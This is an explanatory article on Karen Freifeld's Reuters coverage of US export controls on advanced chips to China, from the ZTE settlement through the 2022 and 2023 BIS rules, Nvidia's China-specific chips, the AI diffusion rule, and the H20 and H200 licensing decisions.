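# Karen Freifeld's Reuters reporting on US chip export controls against China

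## Freifeld's beat and the agency she covers

Karen Freifeld is a New York-based reporter for the news agency Reuters. She covers US export controls, the rules that require government permission to send certain goods, software and technology out of the country or pass them on abroad. The United States uses these rules to keep its most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make such chips, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules, and Freifeld has often reported BIS's plans before the agency announced them.

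Little has been published about Freifeld's career beyond her bylines. Her earlier work covered financial regulation and the courts. In 2015, for example, she reported on New York's first BitLicense, the state's permit for virtual-currency businesses. The Japan Times, which reprints her work, lists her stories on the jail sentence of the Trump Organization's former finance chief and on the documents the FBI seized at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida home, along with a growing number about chips. Her coverage of the ZTE case combined legal and trade reporting.

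### The ZTE settlement

In 2018 Shenzhen-based ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, after Huawei. Reuters had reported in 2012 that ZTE had signed contracts to ship millions of dollars' worth of American hardware and software to Iran's largest telecoms carrier, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation. In March 2016, according to *China's ZTE Said to Settle With U.S. Over Iran Sales* (2017), the department put ZTE on a list of firms that US suppliers could not serve without a licence. A year later ZTE pleaded guilty to illegal exports and paid $892 million. The settlement also included a seven-year "denial order", which would ban ZTE from receiving any American goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction. BIS suspended the order for as long as ZTE kept its promises.

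ZTE had promised to dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. It dismissed the four, but the others kept their bonuses, and ZTE made false statements to the US government about it. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, which was to run until 13 March 2025, according to *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), a client note from the law firm Covington. Reuters broke the news. In *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front*, Stecklow, Freifeld and Jiang (2018) reported that US companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's equipment. Eric Hirschhorn, a former under secretary of commerce who had worked on the case, told them that the ban might well put ZTE out of business. Shares in Acacia Communications, an American supplier that had earned almost a third of its 2017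 revenue from ZTE, fell 35 per cent.

ZTE stopped its major operations. In May President Trump tweeted that he had told Commerce officials to find a way for the company to resume them. On 5 June *China's ZTE signed preliminary agreement to lift US ban* (Freifeld, 2018) set out the terms: a $1 billion fine, a further $400 million in escrow that Washington could seize after another violation, a new board and executive team within 30 days, and visits by US inspectors without first coordinating with Chinese officials. A Commerce spokesman responded that "no definitive agreement has been signed by both parties." Two days later Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced a settlement with the same fine and escrow.

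Freifeld's sources had expected Washington to claim a total penalty of up to $1.7 billion, including $361 million that ZTE had paid under the 2017 agreement with Commerce. Ross instead claimed $2.29 billion, according to the announcement printed in AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*, because he included the full $892 million from 2017. Both totals included the same amount of new money. Ross also announced a team of compliance coordinators, answerable to BIS, who would work inside ZTE for ten years, and a new denial order, suspended for the same period.

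Commerce and ZTE signed the escrow agreement in July, and the department lifted the ban on Friday 13 July, "shortly after the deposit" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). By then the debate had shifted from the deal's terms to the motive behind it. In *ZTE clears hurdle to lift US ban* (2018), Freifeld reported that the department called the case a law enforcement matter unconnected to trade policy. She also reported that Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, had said Trump let ZTE buy American parts again as a personal favour to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and senators of both parties objected to the deal. Marco Rubio, a Republican, said that ZTE "should be put out of business", as Freifeld reported in *US lifts ban on suppliers selling to ZTE* (2018), and the Senate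 passed an amendment meant to reverse the deal.

The deal survived. ZTE's case showed that losing American parts could halt a company of about 80,000 people within weeks, and that a president could restore the supply while negotiating over something else. Whether export controls exist for security or for bargaining has been an open question on this beat ever since.

The ZTE case is still open. The 2018 agreement runs for ten years, and Freifeld and Lynch reported in *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (2025) that the Justice Department was investigating ZTE for bribing foreign officials and that Commerce was reviewing whether the same conduct had breached the agreement. If it had, Commerce could bring back the ban. In the other big Chinese telecoms case on Freifeld's beat, a federal jury in New York convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on 24 November 2026 of violating sanctions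 on Iran, lying to banks, money laundering and stealing trade secrets, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). Freifeld had published an analysis in September 2021 with the headline prediction that admissions by Huawei's chief financial officer would probably not help the government's case.

### How the controls work

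A denial order punishes one offender. Most of BIS's work is more routine. It decides which exports need a licence, and then whether to grant one. The head of the bureau therefore holds what Freifeld, in *Trump eyes Washington trade lawyer for key China post at Commerce Dept*, called "a key post in the U.S.-China tech war". The lawyer in her headline, Jeffrey Kessler, went on to get the job. BIS does not always write the rules it issues. In November 2026 it issued one "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

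Most American exports need no licence. Whether one does depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Control List names the "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, that can require a licence. If a licence is required, the seller applies to BIS for permission for a particular shipment or customer. BIS reviews the application under a preset policy, which may be to presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. The rules still apply after export, so a company abroad may also need a licence to send a controlled American chip to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country.

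The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with US headquarters if the sellers meet reporting requirements. It also restricts sales to overseas data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which lets an agency act first and take comments later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. The public has 60 days from then to comment.

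Other controls apply to particular customers. The Entity List, the US trade blacklist, names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary, or potentially contrary, to American national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled goods to anyone on it. Listing is milder than the order that stopped ZTE, because BIS can still grant licences. For years it was also easier to get around, because it covered only the companies and people named. In November 2020 Huawei, by then on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium, reportedly along with some research teams and design capability. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In September 2025 the United States expanded the blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries,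 which greatly increased the number of companies that needed licences to receive American goods, according to a Freifeld story reprinted in The Japan Times.

BIS can act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the long process of drafting and publishing a rule, but binds only the company that receives it, as Freifeld and Alper (2022) explained in *Biden to hit China with broader curbs*. A competitor that sells a similar product but has not received a letter can keep selling. BIS can drop such a requirement just as quickly. In May 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China, and it withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

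The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods that never enter the United States. If a factory in Taiwan uses American equipment or software to make a chip to a Chinese company's design, the rule can treat the chip as a product of US technology, and the factory then needs a US licence to deliver it. In May 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cover any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. That February, Alexandra Alper and Freifeld had reported that the United States was considering whether to cut Huawei off from global chip suppliers, "with TSMC in crosshairs", according to their headline on the author page at iTnews. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the industry.

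### Why AI chips became a point of control

Before 2018, US export policy toward China was fairly open. According to the Congressional Research Service, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and this trade helped China build its own chip industry. The first Trump administration tightened the rules mainly company by company. The Biden administration kept adding companies, but it also restricted entire classes of technology for all of China, beginning in 2022 with advanced computing chips and the tools to make them.

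Washington restricted chips partly because US officials worried that, under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", commercial advances in chips and AI would also serve the armed forces. Training and running AI systems takes enormous numbers of calculations, and chips called graphics processing units can do very many of them at once. Chips were also a practical target because they are difficult to make and depend on specialised machines and materials from a small group of countries. Washington could therefore achieve much of its aim by getting Japan and the Netherlands to join its restrictions. Using control over AI chips and data centres to influence who can build advanced AI is called compute governance.

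Jim Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Freifeld and Alper in 2022 that the administration had "discovered that chips are a choke point", since China could make neither the chips nor the equipment. He added, "That will change." This is the main difficulty with the policy, because a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to learn to make them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics would rather sell to China and keep its companies dependent on American suppliers. Defenders of the controls can reply that Beijing was seeking self-reliance in chips years before the 2022 rules, and that American sales could fill the gaps in the meantime.

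### How an exclusive on a coming rule comes about

A new control can end a product line overnight, so companies badly want to know about it early, but BIS has little reason to tell them. Officials in the agencies involved know, as do people at the companies and trade groups that have heard from them, but few can speak openly. Freifeld's sources for the June 2018 ZTE story asked for anonymity "because they were not authorized to publicly discuss the matter", a common explanation in this kind of reporting. Documents can also support the reporting. In September 2022, she and Alper had both their sources and a notice in which the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, warned its members of imminent restrictions.

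Each claim in these stories has its own attribution. In the December 2025 story on ZTE, two people said the company might pay more than $1 billion, the figure used in the headline. Only one of them said it might pay $2 billion or more, and only one said Commerce was conducting its own review.

Before publishing, the reporters ask everyone concerned for comment, and most decline or do not reply. The replies they do get need careful reading. In June 2018, Commerce insisted that both sides had not signed a definitive agreement, which was consistent with Freifeld's story even though it sounded like a denial. She had reported only that ZTE had signed a preliminary agreement, and that the amended settlement was still unsigned. Sometimes a useful reply comes after publication. ZTE did not answer before the bribery story came out, but then told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it was in "ongoing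 communication" with the Justice Department. That statement confirmed the investigation but not the sum.

Freifeld reports many of the stories with colleagues. For the April 2018 report on the ZTE ban, Stecklow reported from London, Freifeld from New York and Jiang from Hong Kong. A fourth colleague wrote the story, with contributions from San Francisco, Bangalore and Singapore. Alper has shared bylines with Freifeld since at least 2020, including in iTnews's lists. Nobody outside Reuters can tell which of them obtained a given fact, so credit for a joint exclusive belongs to all the reporters named on it.

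Reuters supplies its text to other outlets, which can make a claim look better supported than it is. The Jakarta Post ran the June 2018 exclusive under Freifeld's name. Radio Farda carried the same Reuters text, *China's ZTE Signed Preliminary Agreement To Lift U.S. Ban*, with its list of contributors. MPR News summarised it in *China's ZTE reportedly strikes preliminary deal to lift U.S. ban* (2018), crediting Reuters and including the Commerce Department's reply. All three reports rely on the same few anonymous sources. ThePrint, an Indian site, published the bribery story with a notice that the text came automatically from the Reuters feed and that the site took no responsibility for the content.

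An exclusive of this kind can show only that people in a position to know described a plan on a certain date. In September 2022, Freifeld and Alper warned that the restrictions they described "could also be changed and the rules published later than expected." Readers also cannot judge why a source talked. An official may want to test the reaction to an idea, and a supplier may hope to stop it. The reports can also move share prices. ZTE's Hong Kong shares jumped about 24 per cent in July 2018 on the Reuters report that the escrow agreement was signed, and dropped more than 12 per cent after the bribery story.

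The surest way to check Freifeld's reporting is against the official text, when there is one. Within two days, the official text confirmed the ZTE terms she had reported. "Is informed" letters are harder to check because BIS sends them privately, and the public may learn of them only from the recipients or the press. For the May 2025 letters on chip-design software, the Congressional Research Service cited a statement by Synopsys, one of the affected companies, and a news story by Freifeld.

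## How the rules decide which chips and chipmaking tools are restricted

The "is informed" letters that the Commerce Department sent to five American companies in 2022 applied only to those companies, so their competitors could still sell. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, now needed a licence to supply Chinese factories working at finer than 14 nanometres. (The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer.) Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, had to stop shipping several of them to China. In September 2022 Freifeld and Alper reported that the department planned to turn these letters into general rules the following month. The rules could also cover Intel and the start-up Cerebras Systems, which were competing for Nvidia's market. A senior Commerce official declined to discuss the plan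 but said the department generally looked to codify such letters.

The Wire China, a magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reported in 2025 that President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, before the letters to Nvidia and AMD. When he approved them, Nvidia was preparing full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy any.

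### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rules on 7 October, and they closely matched the exclusive. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all exporters. It also covered computers containing the chips, as one of the reporters' sources had expected. That mattered to Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro Computer, whose servers used Nvidia's A100 chip. The story also reported that the US Chamber of Commerce had told its members that more Chinese supercomputing organisations would join the Entity List, but the rule instead tightened the terms for 28 organisations already on it.

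The rules went further than the letters, as Freifeld and Alper had written they probably would. *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules* (Nellis, Freifeld and Alper, 2022) described a measure to cut China off from certain chips made anywhere in the world with American equipment. BIS did this by widening the foreign direct product rule, which it had already used against Huawei. It also told Americans they needed a licence to help develop or produce certain advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

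Another measure blocked shipments of a broad range of chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. Nellis and colleagues reported that the rule defined a supercomputer as a system with more than 100 petaflops of computing power within 6,400 square feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) The legal text sets the limit at 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 of the less precise 32-bit kind, within 41,600 cubic feet, and gives the floor area only as an example for racks 6.5 feet high. Two industry sources told the reporters that the definition could also catch commercial data centres at Chinese technology companies. The figures support this, since the space holds 400 racks of the size BIS assumed and fewer than 3,000 H100s would reach the limit, based on the 64-bit speed in Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from a cloud-computing vendor.

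At a briefing the day before the rules came out, senior officials admitted that no ally had promised to adopt similar measures. One of them told reporters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government to keep the rules targeted and to work with other countries. China's foreign ministry called the rules an abuse of trade measures meant to reinforce American "technological hegemony". The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, welcomed them, according to VOA's *US Aims to Hobble China's Chip Industry With Sweeping New Export Rules*.

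Companies also complained to BIS directly. One told the agency that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and others wanted more time before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. By the same reasoning, a Reuters exclusive published weeks before a rule also gives Chinese buyers time to stock up.

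### How Nvidia designed chips around the first test

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two limits at once. The first was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. BIS set the second limit, for interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips), at 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train large AI models on many chips working together, so a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for training them.

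The bandwidth limit covered any chip "programmable to have" the restricted speed, so Nvidia had to make new versions for China rather than add a setting that buyers could reverse. According to the Congressional Research Service, these versions of the A100 and H100, called the A800 and H800, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, a third below the limit. Nvidia did not need to reduce their computing power, because a chip under either limit could go to China without a licence.

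*The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, reports that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which surprised many American policymakers, largely on H800s and another Nvidia chip for China, the H20. If that is right, good engineers could work around slow connections between chips, and the bandwidth limit had been less effective than BIS hoped.

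### The October 2023 exclusive and the published rule

Officials argued for months about where to move the line between allowed and restricted chips. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, a person told The Wire China, but the White House and three other agencies refused. A former senior Commerce official recalled that Nvidia had "wanted no line to be drawn", and thought the company might have had more say over where the line went if it had accepted that there would be one.

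Freifeld reported the outcome first, in Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* (October 2023), with additional reporting by Max Cherney. Her account of the new test relied on a US official who would not be named. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rules that week. Its summary, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, and the full text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), support her account on almost every point.

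The official had told her that the government would drop the bandwidth test, so that computing power alone could be enough to restrict a chip. BIS did so and kept the computing power limit at 4,800, renaming the measure "total processing performance". The official had also mentioned "performance density" but declined to elaborate. BIS defined it as total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-flat transistors. This was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying more small chips, each below 4,800, and combining them. A data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more now needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 1,600. Neither Freifeld's story nor BIS's summary mentioned this minimum, which exempts dense chips with low total performance.

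For chips just below the line, Freifeld reported that companies would have to notify the government before shipping to China, and could go ahead unless it objected. The final rule gave officials 25 days to decide. It applied to data-centre chips in either of two ranges:

- total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- total processing performance of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

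As Freifeld had reported, BIS also exempted most consumer chips but asked for notice of the most powerful ones, and it invited comments on cloud computing without restricting it. She had written only that the rules "may" stop Chinese companies' units abroad from getting the chips, and the rules did include a measure to do so.

In her story, Freifeld did not mention how many more countries the rules would cover. The 2022 chip controls had applied first to China and then also to Macau. BIS extended them to every country under a US arms embargo, where it would normally refuse a licence, and to another group of countries, where it would normally grant one. One reason it gave was the diversion of chips through third countries.

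China's foreign ministry objected before the rules were released, telling Washington to stop "politicizing and weaponizing trade and tech issues". Nvidia declined to comment to Freifeld. Its chief financial officer had said in June that losing the A800 and H800 would have no immediate material impact on its results.

### Putting three chips through both tests

The rules and the chips' published specifications are enough to work out why Nvidia could sell the H800 in China for a time, and the H20 for longer. The formula in the 2023 rule is:

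total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. Manufacturers usually count each step as two operations, so the first two terms multiplied together give the speed on the data sheet. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts.

NVIDIA's data sheet for the main server version of the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the work. BIS counts speed without sparsity, which is half that, or 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 bits gives a total processing performance of 15,832. Dividing that by the chip's area, 814 square millimetres according to Spheron, gives a density of about 19.4.

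The H800 had as much computing power as the H100 at some settings used in AI work, Freifeld reported, so the two chips have roughly the same score. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 2,368. The H20 is a cut-down H100 with the same area, so its density is about 2.9.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
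| Total processing performance | 15,832 | about 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | about 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 2022 test: 4,800 and 600 gigabytes a second | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| 2023 test: 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| 2023 notice for chips just below the line | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not needed |

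The H800 passed the first test only because its connections were slow, so it failed once BIS stopped counting connection speed. Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, weeks after the new rules came out. This time it cut the computing power by 85 per cent and kept the fast connections, which the rules no longer limited.

The H20 narrowly avoided even the notice requirement. Its total processing performance is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 at which the first range begins, and its density is below the 3.2 needed for the second. The chip's size kept its density down, because the rule counts the whole area of the chip, including the many H100 processing blocks that Nvidia had switched off. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, it would have had to notify the government. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis,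 described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

Published comparisons with "the threshold" can be confusing because the rule contains several. The Institute for Progress says the H100 has almost ten times the limit on total processing performance, which is true of the 1,600 minimum. The H100 has only 3.3 times the 4,800 level, at which a chip needs a licence regardless of its density.

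The H20 weakened the controls more for some uses than for others. It would take between six and seven H20s to match the raw computing power of one H100, a serious disadvantage in training. But running a finished model, known as inference, often depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, and neither test measured memory. For some work, the H20, which BIS allowed, was better equipped than the H100, which it had banned. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and could read it at 4 terabytes a second. The H100 had 80 gigabytes and could read it at 3.35 terabytes a second.

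Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process" and that the agency repeatedly had to update it as new information emerged. Nvidia's results suggest that redesigning its chips was worthwhile. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total fell from 21 to 13 per cent because sales elsewhere grew faster. The H20 did not require a licence until April 2025.

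### Tools, memory and the pressure on allies

Limits on buying AI chips would matter much less if China could make its own, so BIS restricted chipmaking tools as well. It defined many of them by what they can do. One entry in the 2022 rule covers machines that can fill deep openings less than 40 nanometres wide with tungsten or cobalt, without leaving gaps and at temperatures below 500 degrees Celsius. Chinese chipmakers could adjust to numerical limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Changxin Memory Technologies reportedly recalculated the features of its memory chips to fall outside the 2022 controls.

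American toolmakers complained that the rules held them back while foreign rivals, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, kept selling. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called the American rules "a down payment" to show the allies that Washington would bear some of the cost. In January 2023 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow the American lead.

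Freifeld then covered the Dutch and Japanese export controls, as the headlines and summaries on her author page at The Japan Times show. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would restrict exports of chip technology. By July Japan had chosen broad equipment controls that did not single out China, but officials in Tokyo still feared retaliation, perhaps a Chinese ban on Japanese electric cars. Explaining Japan's choice, Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that the government could accept the lost sales, but "we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

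The agreement left out much of what Washington wanted. The three governments disagreed over which Chinese companies and which tools to restrict, and over whether their citizens could service machines already in China. Servicing matters because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, and a ban on new sales doesn't affect the machines a factory already has. In April 2024 Freifeld reported that the United States would press the Dutch over ASML's service contracts, and that its export policy chief was due to meet the Dutch government and the company the following Monday. In June she reported that Washington was talking to allies about adding 11 more Chinese factories to a restricted list. According to The Wire China, the Dutch and Japanese did tighten their controls, but by less than the Americans wanted.

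In December 2024 BIS, acting on its own, extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. It also restricted tools that can be used to make both old and new generations of chips, and added about 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List.

The same package restricted sales of HBM to all of China. Some experts consider HBM a critical bottleneck for Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, and Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington to relax the control. But the H20, which has HBM built in, remained available to Chinese buyers into 2025. Changxin, which leads China's effort to make its own HBM, was not on the Entity List as of September 2025 and could still buy American equipment. A person familiar with the toolmakers' talks with the government told The Wire China that the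 companies had kept "a ton of business in China" by persuading many officials to accept narrow, targeted rules.

Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by 38 per cent between 2021 and 2024, to $4.2 billion, but were still three times their 2014 level, according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures exclude American equipment that reached China through other countries.

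### Foreign-owned factories in China

The South Korean memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China that use American equipment. Under the 2022 rule, BIS would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese-owned plant, but it would consider applications case by case if the owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. Reuters had reported this more lenient treatment before the rule came out. South Korea's industry ministry expected no significant disruption to equipment supplies but wanted talks with American officials to reduce the uncertainty.

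The companies' Chinese plants also had "validated end-user" status under a programme that BIS created in 2007, which lets approved sites receive specified American goods without a separate licence each time. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was withdrawing this status from Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, and it applied a similar restriction to TSMC. American equipment for the plants would again need a licence, though shipments were not banned. The change took effect for the Korean companies on 31 December 2025. When BIS made the announcement, current and former officials were telling The Wire China that licence approvals had almost stopped.

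## How chip sales to China and other countries are licensed

Companies can still export chips above the limits with a licence from BIS, and a president can change the licensing policy much faster than engineers can redesign a chip. The US government has reversed its licensing policy several times since January 2025. Freifeld reported some of these reversals early, while other outlets broke some of the largest stories.

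### The AI diffusion rule

The October 2023 rules required licences for China and a group of other countries, but much of the world could still buy AI chips freely. A Chinese company could look for a seller in one of the unrestricted countries, or rent computing power from a data centre there. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, Alper and Freifeld's *Major cloud providers could get key role in AI chip access* described a draft rule meant to address both workarounds.

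Two people familiar with the draft told Reuters that large cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft would act as gatekeepers. A company that reported key information to the US government and blocked Chinese access to the chips could offer AI computing overseas without a licence. Officials based the idea partly on an agreement that let Microsoft supply AI technology to G42, a firm in the United Arab Emirates. Companies without gatekeeper status would compete for licences to import fewer chips into each country.

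The Commerce Department released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners | No licence needed |
| 2 | Most of the world | Licence needed, with a cap on each company's computing power in each country; approved data centres could import under a general permission |
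| 3 | China, Russia, North Korea and others | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The rule was close to the draft Alper and Freifeld had described. Their sources had counted 19 exempt allies, and their story did not mention the new controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule also exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100-class chips, so a university or small company could avoid the licensing process.

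The argument for the rule was that the US government could not keep chips from China by restricting sales to China alone. AFP's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as saying the rule would make it "hard for our strategic competitors to use smuggling and remote access" to get around the controls. A cap limits how many chips can be smuggled out of a country, even if nobody catches the smugglers. The rule also rewarded governments and companies that bought from suppliers the US government trusted.

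Critics objected to the number of friendly countries in the second tier. Geoffrey Gertz, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, told Alper and Freifeld that partners were wary of "the United States acting as a unilateral arbiter" of access to AI chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google and AMD, complained that the administration was rushing out a complex rule without consulting industry. Smugglers could also exploit the exemption for small orders by setting up several companies and having each place one.

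Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo delayed the rule for 120 days, which gave the Trump administration time to change it. In April 2025 Freifeld reported that Trump officials were considering changes, possibly including scrapping the tiers. Without the tiers, according to the summary in The Japan Times, Washington could use chips as an even more powerful negotiating tool in trade talks. It could negotiate access with each country separately and ask for something in return, instead of treating every country in a tier alike.

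In May Freifeld reported that the administration would rescind and replace the diffusion rule, which a Commerce spokeswoman called "overly complex" and "unenforceable". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission on 13 May, as the 120 days were running out. BIS had never enforced the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026, when it issued replacement restrictions on remote access and on sales to five countries. These restrictions show that the Trump administration had come to share its predecessor's concern about third countries, though they are much narrower than worldwide caps.

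### The H20, design software and rare earths

Meanwhile, US officials were tightening the controls on China itself. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the October 2023 limits, and it was the main AI chip the company could still sell there. On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to do so. On 14 April, they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement the next day, along with up to $5.5 billion in charges for inventory and purchase commitments.

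Potkin and Mo reported in *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (Reuters) that major Chinese cloud companies had still been expecting their H20s by the end of the year. Nvidia's sales team in China did not seem to know about the restriction either. Nvidia had taken $18 billion of H20 orders since January, more than its revenue from China in the previous financial year. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners in Singapore, told the reporters that Washington was in effect pushing these customers towards Huawei.

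At the end of May, Freifeld reported that BIS had also begun requiring licences to sell China chip-design software, chemicals for making semiconductors and other goods. Engineers need the software to lay out and check a modern chip, so the curbs threatened chips that Chinese companies designed themselves as well as those they bought abroad. According to The Japan Times, the restrictions appeared to target "choke points" in important industries.

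China also had leverage, through its control over the supply of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many other products. BIS dropped the software requirement in early July, once Beijing had agreed to license magnet exports again. By mid-July Nvidia was planning to resume H20 sales in China, and Freifeld reported that US officials had described those sales as part of the rare earths talks.

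The software curbs are hard to explain as a security measure alone. A Chinese chip designer posed the same military risk in July as in May, and only the supply of magnets had changed. The deal could also be defended on security grounds, since American factories, including arms makers, need the magnets. But it showed Beijing that it could get a control lifted by withholding materials, which gives it a reason to do so again. The Congressional Research Service notes that former US officials raised a similar concern, because Washington had previously refused to bargain over its controls. It also cites a Financial Times report that BIS had held back other measures against China during the tariff talks.

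### The 15 per cent share

In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service cites Financial Times stories for both the licences and the payment.

The 15 per cent payment was open to legal challenge whether it was a tax or a fee. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and although it allows user fees, the law on export controls bars BIS from charging a fee to consider or issue a licence. The Congressional Research Service said both provisions could be relevant, depending on facts that were still emerging. It suggested that Congress could either ban such payments or allow BIS to charge fees.

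Members of both parties had objected to the H20 sales before the payment became public. In July, five Democratic senators wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and so did John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China. The payment gave them another reason to worry, because a government that takes a share of sales has a financial interest in approving them.

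In August, Freifeld reported that Trump had suggested he might allow sales to China of a less powerful version of Blackwell, the chip generation after the H20's. More than a year later, Nvidia still could not sell Blackwell chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The H20 did not sell well either, because Beijing no longer wanted it. At the end of July, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's security, and in August the authorities urged companies to avoid it. CRS thought China might use the security complaint to press for technical disclosures and better chips.

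### The H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent going to the United States. Albergotti (2025) broke the story for the news site Semafor in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and is far more powerful than the H20.

Some White House officials had concluded that the controls had largely failed. DeepSeek and Alibaba had built world-class AI models despite them, and Huawei was progressing rapidly with its own chips. When China refused the H20, Huawei no longer had to compete with it. The officials hoped that the H200 was good enough for Beijing to allow it in, and that Chinese developers would then keep building around American products.

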